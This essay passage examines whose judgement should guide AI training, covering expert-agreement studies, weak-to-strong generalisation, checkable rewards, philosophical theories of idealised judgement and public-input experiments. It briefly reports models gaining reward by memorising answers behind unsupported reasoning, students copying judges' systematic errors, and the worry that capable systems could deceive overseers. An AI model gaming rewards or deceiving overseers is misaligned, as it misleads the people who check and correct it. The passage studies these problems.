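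Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers. A reader commenting on *TASTE* objects that neither side had enough time. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models used little text and couldn't search the web. More fundamentally, the test measures how well models predict the researchers' preferences, but nobody trained a model on them, so the scores don't show what training on experts' preferences could achieve.

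A model can match the experts and still be wrong. Baig and colleagues used the researchers' judgement as the standard because they had no independent measure of a proposal's quality. A model that identified a promising proposal the researchers had underrated would therefore score lower.

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to reproduce the judgement of individual experts. Nine specialists in language technology and IT had scored business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity and innovativeness. The team adapted an 8-billion-parameter model to each specialist in several ways. Even with the best method for each specialist, the model matched only 23% to 46% of that person's scores exactly.

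In one of these methods, the team edited the model using information about the expert's background. When they added the expert's written criteria, the model matched seven of the nine experts less closely. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words. They also point out that the experts wrote their criteria after scoring, so the criteria may describe reasons that didn't guide the scores.

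Some experts also changed their minds when they rescored a set of proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. All the percentages for this test are multiples of 12.5%, so it may have involved as few as eight scores. The model probably also caused part of the poor match. It matched only 4% of scores for innovativeness, fewer than random guesses would match on a ten-point scale, so it may have been using the wrong part of the scale.

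If experts disagree about a proposal because some of them misread it, combining their scores should give a better estimate of its quality. But if they disagree because one values novelty and another values a large market, the average may reflect a standard that none of them holds.

### Training a stronger model on weaker labels

When nobody can label difficult work well, a developer might hope that a capable model will learn what its judges were trying to reward instead of copying their mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this with a small model in place of the human judges:

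1. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, with some errors.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do.

They reported the share of the gap that the student recovered:

share recovered = (student − small model) / (larger model with correct labels − small model)

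If the small model is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the larger model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the other two.

| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20% even with very weak labellers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest labellers, sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size |
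| Predicting which response people preferred | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% |

In nearly every setting, students outperformed the models that had labelled their training data. The language results improved greatly when Burns and colleagues changed the loss to reward the student for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, the share of the performance gap recovered rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. But the results were poorest on the task closest to RLHF, which used the comparisons that trained ChatGPT's reward models.

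A student model can outperform its teacher if the two have learned different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) explores complementary knowledge as an explanation for how a student that is right 60% of the time could learn from a teacher that is right 70% of the time and reach 75%. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that something like this can happen in simplified models. The student learns the easy features of the task from the teacher's labels, and its earlier training supplies harder ones that the teacher can't represent.

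Whether a model can become more accurate than the judge it learns from depends on the pattern of the judge's errors as well as their number. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 answers as correct or incorrect and gets 200 wrong. If the errors are scattered, the simplest rule that fits the labels well is "correct answers are good", which matches 800 of them. A model that can already tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent will probably learn that rule and end up more accurate than the judge. If all 200 errors are instead wrong answers that the judge accepted because they cited a source, the rule "answers are good if they are correct or cite a source" could fit all 1,000 labels. The judge is still 80% accurate, but the model is now likely to learn to favor wrong answers that cite a source.

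Burns and colleagues warn of this danger when errors are systematic and easy to learn, and their initial experiments with different kinds of error support the warning. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would reproduce all the errors and recover none of the gap. In practice, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. On the reward-modelling task, however, accuracy often peaked partway through training and then fell as the student began to fit the mistakes. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding that point requires the correct labels.

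Human errors may be easier for a model to copy than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, so they may easily predict what a person would approve of. A preference for confident answers is a simple pattern that appears in many labels, which makes it the kind of error a student model would learn. The experiments' results may also be too favourable, because the pre-training text contained many examples of human-level work on similar tasks. A model that has to exceed human ability won't have such examples to learn from.

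Later work on reward models gives another reason for caution, since a model's gains over the weaker model that labelled its training data may shrink or disappear on new data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 8 billion parameters (the students) on labels from models with 1 to 1.7 billion (the teachers). They then tested the students on other datasets meant to measure the same quality, either helpfulness or harmlessness. One student beat its teacher by 1.5 percentage points on the dataset it had learned from but by only 0.5 points on another, and some students did worse than their teachers on new data. Penalizing students for moving too far from their original internal representations often helped, but one student trained this way on one helpfulness dataset still scored 2.6 points below its teacher on another.

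In one of these tests, the student recovered more than 1,500% of the gap. That is possible only if training on the original labels had given the larger model almost no advantage over the small one. The model used as the ceiling was trained on noisy preference labels, so it was a poor measure of what the student could have learned.

### Answers that a program can check

The judges' competence matters much less when a program can check the answer. Comparing a number with a known solution, or running code against a set of tests, takes no more skill for a hard problem than for an easy one. A model rewarded on the basis of these checks can therefore keep improving after its solutions become too difficult for annotators to follow.

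Tabarrok (2026), in *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*, quotes results from TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics with checkable answers. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less, while physicists in neighbouring fields would need considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, answered 98% correctly for an average of under $3 per problem. This test result doesn't show which part of the model's training produced the ability. But few annotators could have chosen reliably between two of its solutions, while anyone with the answer key can mark the final result.

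A model trained with a checker is rewarded only for what the checker tests. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that some models quickly reached high rewards by giving correct answers with reasoning that didn't support them. These models had memorised answers and did poorly on new problems. When checkable problems were scarce or the rewards unreliable, success depended largely on what the model was like before reinforcement learning, and earlier training on worked reasoning was essential.

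People can also make mistakes when they write the checker. If a set of tests never tries an empty input, a program that crashes only on empty input still gets full marks, however long training continues. Many questions in preference data also have no answer key. In the painkiller example, a program could compare the stated dose with a pharmacology handbook, but it couldn't decide whether the 40% who want caveats should get them.

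## Idealised judgement as the standard

In the painkiller example, some of the 40% who want caveats or the 60% who don't may be mistaken about the facts. A developer could therefore aim for idealised judgement, meaning what people would judge if they were better informed, more consistent or more reflective. Philosophers have developed several versions of this standard, mostly as theories of what is right or of what is good for a person. They disagree about whom to idealise, how far to idealise them, and whether the idealised people would agree.

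### The same votes with different corrected verdicts

Votes alone can't show what people would want if they knew more. Suppose 3 in 1,000 people who read the direct answer will accidentally take a double dose of paracetamol, and each voter wants caveats only if that risk is above a personal limit. Everyone in group 1 wrongly believes the risk is 1.5 in 1,000. Everyone in group 2 knows the true figure.

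| | Members' limits (per 1,000) | Vote | Vote once everyone knows the true risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 19 | Direct answer, 3–2 | Caveats, 4–1 |
| Group 2 | 1, 1, 4, 5, 6 | Direct answer, 3–2 | Direct answer, 3–2 |

A reward model receives the same five labels from each group, so no way of counting, weighting or fitting them can recover both corrected verdicts. Asking each person twice wouldn't help, because the members of group 1 would repeat their mistake. Prelec and colleagues used a similar argument to show that votes and confidence can't always identify the right answer to a factual question.

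To tell the groups apart, the developer has to find out what the voters believe about the risk, or how they vote after learning it. A language model might infer some of this. If its training data includes the true risk and evidence that people usually underestimate it, the model could predict that many voters would change their minds. But that prediction would rely on information outside the votes, and standard preference training rewards the model for matching the votes people actually cast.

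Whether the developer corrects people before or after pooling their views also matters. If the members of group 1 are each told the true risk and then vote, they choose caveats 4–1. The developer could instead average their five limits into a single group standard of 5 in 1,000. The true risk is 3 in 1,000, so that standard favours the direct answer. The person with a limit of 19 has only one vote out of five but pulls the average far above everyone else's limit. If the group standard were the median limit, which is 2, both procedures would choose caveats, so the size of the problem depends on the method of pooling.

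### Firth's ideal observer

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer is an imaginary judge, not an improved version of the voters. According to an encyclopaedia entry hosted by EPFL, a Swiss university, the observer knows every nonmoral fact, perceives or imagines everything vividly, has no personal stake, is dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth limits the observer's knowledge to nonmoral facts because a definition of "right" that relied on someone who already knew what was right would be circular.

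In the painkiller case, such an observer would know that the risk is 3 in 1,000. The observer could also imagine exactly what a double dose is like for the person who takes it, and how tiresome the caveats are for everyone who doesn't need them.

Firth's definition refers to *any* ideal observer, so it builds agreement into the meaning of "right" and "wrong". If ideal observers reacted differently to an act, it would be false to call the act either right or wrong. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends this feature. If "wrong" meant "my community disapproves", two communities could give opposite verdicts without contradicting each other, whereas on Firth's theory they are making conflicting claims about the same observers. This explains what people disagree about but gives no reason to expect ideal observers to agree. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense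 of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, cites the philosopher Thomas Carson on the possibility that they would agree about some moral issues and not others.

Firth himself wrote that any plausible account of the observer would be "a partial description of God". Ben-Moshe objects that people could not find out the verdicts of such a remote judge and would have no clear reason to follow them. He prefers eighteenth-century philosopher Adam Smith's "impartial spectator". People notice that the onlookers who judge them are often biased or badly informed, and they gradually learn to imagine one who is neither.

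Ben-Moshe divides this process into two stages. People first imagine an informed spectator who applies their own society's standards fairly. In a society of slaveholders, that spectator might weigh every slaveholder's interests equally and ignore the slaves. Only the universal spectator of the second stage takes everyone affected into account. Correcting annotators' factual mistakes and removing their personal stakes may therefore get a developer only to the first stage. If the annotators share a prejudice about whose interests count, they could still hold it after learning all the relevant facts.

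### Better-informed versions of ourselves

Full-information accounts begin with an actual person. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton identified a person's good with what a fully informed and perfectly rational version of that person would want the actual one to want. In his example, which the blog Atheist Ethicist (2016) retells, a dehydrated tourist called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but milk would make him feel worse and water would help. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink water.

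The informed self advises the actual self instead of setting an example, because the two have different needs. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong by crazy88 and a co-author, describes someone who wants to see a film. This person should look up the showtimes, but their fully informed self would have no desire to, since it would already know them.

This account does not require people to agree, because different things can be good for different people. For moral rightness, Railton pools their interests: an act is right if people with full and vivid information would rationally approve of it while counting equally the interests of everyone it might affect. A developer who adopted this standard would still have to compare the strength of different people's interests, which pairwise votes do not record.

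Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called the whole approach unworkable. One of his four objections is that a person's outlook changes over time, so each person has many fully informed selves, at 20, at 50 and so on, who may give conflicting advice. Picking one of them seems arbitrary, and combining them means deciding how to weigh their views against each other, which is the same problem as pooling the views of different people.

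Sobel also argues that some lives can only be judged by living them, and that living one may leave a person unable to judge another fairly. The best remedy he finds is an adviser who lives each life in turn, forgets it before starting the next, and recovers all the memories at the end. But remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. His last objection is that an adviser used to perfection might think the ordinary person's life so limited that the person would be better off dead.

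The philosopher Connie Rosati raised two further problems, which Norlin (1995) sets out in a review. First, people may not care what their adviser wants for them. A tactless person's adviser needs empathy to understand how that person's friends feel, but a tactless person without empathy may be unmoved by the adviser's wishes. Second, Rosati doubts that such an adviser could exist. Anyone able to appreciate fully both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" might have no settled personality on which to base a preference. Norlin replies that she shows this adviser to be hard to imagine, not impossible. He adds that her arguments apply to advisers who know everything, and might not apply to one who knew only what the actual person is capable of knowing.

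These objections are strongest when the choice is between whole ways of living. The members of group 1 are missing one number, which they could learn without becoming different people. Idealisation is much harder to apply to questions such as how an assistant should behave towards a lonely user who treats it as a friend. Knowing what each kind of life is like from the inside might change what that user cares about, and then it isn't obvious whether the assistant should follow the user's current preferences or the changed ones.

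### Whether informed people would agree

Group 1 is still divided after learning the true risk, and group 2, which was fully informed from the start, split 3–2. Such lasting disagreement would undermine the standard that the philosopher Michael Smith defended in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that something is desirable if everyone would want it once their beliefs and desires were free of ignorance, error and incoherence. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains that he required everyone to converge because two well-informed and coherent people can still want very different things. Without convergence, what is desirable would depend on whose desires one consulted.

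Smith also thought we had reason to be somewhat confident that desires would converge. Sobel's *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (1999) argued that Smith had justified neither the requirement nor the confidence, and *Converging on values* (1999) gave several more reasons for pessimism. Smith now believes that the book's approach led to "a dead end". He still thinks everyone is subject to the same moral requirements, but he tries to derive them from what it is to be an agent who can know the world and satisfy desires in it.

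No experiment can settle whether people would still disagree if they were fully informed, because there are no fully informed people to test. If some disagreements would remain, a developer who uses idealised judgements in place of people's actual ones still has to choose a rule for combining them.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied idealisation to the whole of humanity. He was looking for an initial goal to give a superintelligent AI, not a way to train assistants. In his simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and decides to ask for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is to have box B.

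Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Under the third condition, if Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to outgrow hatred, his extrapolated volition doesn't include the murder. The fourth condition requires an AI to also predict how people would influence each other as they developed.

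Under this scheme, correcting people and pooling their views partly overlap. crazy88 and a co-author quote a variant by Nick Tarleton that separates the two steps. The AI would first extrapolate each individual completely, and the extrapolated individuals would then negotiate. The two designs could easily reach different results, since people who develop together may persuade each other of things none of them would have come to believe alone.

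Yudkowsky's AI is meant to act on people's extrapolated wishes only where they agree, which he says is "not a simple question of a majority vote". A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Steering humanity towards one specific future would take more agreement than ruling one out. If the wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call a programmer or shut down. Later in the document he questions these rules, because requiring broad agreement could make a flawed initial design too hard to replace.

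An AI that acts only where people agree makes disagreement less dangerous, but it would have little to act on if people agreed about little. Yudkowsky suggests that this could be a problem even for one person. He imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, studying for years until he can specify one. The different people Fred could become would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of those people as himself. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* draws a similar contrast between a forager who hopes to become chief and a computer scientist absorbed by a question about a mathematical game.

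Yudkowsky uses the term "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person who has it. Fred would accept the point about the boxes at once, and group 1 would probably accept the point about paracetamol almost as fast. Yudkowsky thinks it is wrong for people helping other people to go much further than that. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand, because people extrapolate unreliably and are too ready to interfere in others' lives for their own good. He thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence. Present-day assistants seem much closer to the position of a person helping a friend, since they too can easily be wrong about what a user would come to want.

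CEV inherits some of Sobel's objections, because an AI that extrapolates humanity may first have to extrapolate individuals. crazy88 and a co-author suggest simulating many versions of a person, from different starting times and along different paths, and letting them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This gives the conflicting versions a way to decide without requiring amnesia. They admit that it doesn't clearly remove the worry about being better off dead. They also point out that CEV only has to find out what is good for someone well enough to be useful, not define it, so an imperfect parliament might do.

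One commenter on the post asks why a parliament should be an acceptable way to combine one person's selves when nobody accepts it as the final solution for combining different people. Another describes the problem CEV is meant to solve, which also applies to preference training. If someone mistakes a glass of bleach for water, an accurate model of them will predict that they choose the bleach. To help them, an AI has to separate what they want from what they believe, and replace the false belief.

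### Approval as the source of facts about values

On another view, human approval is the only source of facts about human values, so an AI's action that nobody would endorse, even under the best conditions for judging it, is by definition out of line with human values. Some AI safety researchers conclude that people will always have to check what an AI has learned about values, however well it predicts them. They suggest involving people from varied cultures and giving them time to deliberate, incentives for careful thought, and AI assistance in noticing inconsistencies, rather than relying on quick clicks on a preferred response.

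Even if approval is the only source of values, a person's approval can be mistaken by their own standards. Two members of group 1 approve of the direct answer because they think the risk is below their limit of 2 in 1,000. The limit is their own, but the actual risk is above it. If they learned this, they would probably say that they had been wrong about the answer, not that their values had changed.

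A standard based on what people would approve of "under the best conditions" gives some approvals more weight than others, and it leaves open which conditions are best. People's considered conclusions depend on what they happen to have read and on how others frame the arguments. If one panel began with injury statistics and another with complaints about patronising medical advice, both could deliberate carefully and reach opposite verdicts. A developer who chooses between these procedures is therefore partly choosing the verdict. Asking people which procedure they approve of does not solve this, since that question needs a procedure too. Yudkowsky accepts this circularity and wants the AI to extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish it to.

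The philosopher David Enoch has argued that anyone who grounds value in people's desires has no good reason to correct those desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, reports Enoch's comparison with a watch. Changing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and there would be nothing to repair. Enoch thinks correcting people's desires likewise makes sense only if there is an independent fact about what is good for them.

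Sobel had earlier attacked full-information accounts, but he replies that information makes a desire respond to what the option is really like. A careful test of someone's favourite ice cream might have them cleanse their palate between flavours. This improves the test even though only their own liking determines the favourite. The same seems true of the painkiller vote, because Group 1 voted for an answer with a risk of 1.5 in 1,000, and no such answer was available.

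Defenders of human approval argue that a panel would still be needed even if an AI could predict its verdicts, because people would have to help test whether the predictions were accurate. They also worry that a capable system might learn to deceive its overseers. Neither point shows that a panel's verdict is always better than a prediction of it, but both are good reasons to keep asking people while nobody can check the predictions in any other way.

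### Standards for a role instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that preferences are the wrong basic target, even if they are consistent. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, and a ranking of options leaves those out. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning they can't be compared on a common scale, so a person may have no complete ranking for an AI to learn. The paper proposes aligning an AI with standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and having everyone with a stake negotiate and agree on those standards.

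For example, a pharmacist may ask customers what else they are taking, even if most of them find the question tedious, because asking is part of doing the job properly. Customers with quite different attitudes to risk can accept that standard. The proposal therefore doesn't depend on informed people coming to want the same things, which is an advantage over Smith's original account.

Negotiating a standard doesn't remove the need for better information. If the people negotiating all believe that the risk of a double dose is half its true size, they may agree on a standard that most of them would reject if they learned the facts. They may also have unequal power, or fail to agree. The paper's main contribution is to ask people for reasons and rules that they can examine together, which a set of separate comparisons doesn't provide.

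### Attempts to get closer

Nobody can train a model on fully idealised judgements, but researchers have tried to collect more considered ones. Conitzer and colleagues expect wider public input to bring more accurate feedback on factual questions and broader acceptance of the resulting system. Those benefits need separate tests because people may accept a bad decision. A group may also agree either because its members have learned something or because the dissenters have given up.

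Deliberation could improve value judgements by correcting the beliefs behind them. If one member of group 1 knew the true risk and told the others, two of them would change their votes. If nobody knew it, an hour of discussion might only make everyone more confident. A good experiment would therefore record participants' beliefs about the relevant facts before and after they talk. It would also have separate groups discuss the same question, because agreement within each group means little if the groups reach different conclusions.

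The best-known system for helping groups deliberate is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of small groups each wrote an opinion on a British political question. A language model drafted several possible group statements, a reward model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to revise it. Unlike ordinary RLHF, this method kept each person's predicted ranking separate until the vote, so the rule for combining them was explicit.

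In experiments with more than 5,000 people, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points. These results measure acceptance and agreement, but they don't show that people judged the questions better afterwards. The system didn't check facts, so if a group began with a shared false belief, the system's statement could express that belief clearly and fairly.

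In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write principles for a model. About 1,000 American adults proposed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes through Polis, an online platform where participants vote on each other's statements but can't reply. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, which overlapped by roughly half with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories.

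The votes in this project measured agreement about principles. The lower bias score is an improvement by a standard researchers chose, and it could have come from the wording of a few principles. The participants didn't discuss the principles, and nobody corrected their factual beliefs, so the constitution records what they already thought. Voting on general principles may still bring out more considered views than choosing between two responses, because people say directly what they want a model to do. But the project didn't test whether participants would have kept their principles after seeing how the model applied them.

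In 2025 OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to prompts on which people's values differ. OpenAI reported that they largely agreed with the document, and it changed some passages where they didn't. This comparison again measures agreement, here between a sample of the public and a company's existing rules. The company decided which disagreements would lead to changes, so in Coyne's terms the participants supplied evidence but had no authority.

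Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, want to extend public decisions beyond the choice of principles to whether to build a system at all, which data to collect, who labels it and what the training should reward. Few of the people affected are experts in machine learning, so Bachmann and colleagues expect many will need to deliberate before they can form useful preferences. Alternatively, advocacy groups or regulators with technical knowledge could represent them. They also suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers should decide how much weight each group's preferences get at each stage, to prevent developers from using technical arguments to override the public. The paper proposes a framework and reports no experiments, so it offers no evidence on whether deliberation would improve people's judgements.
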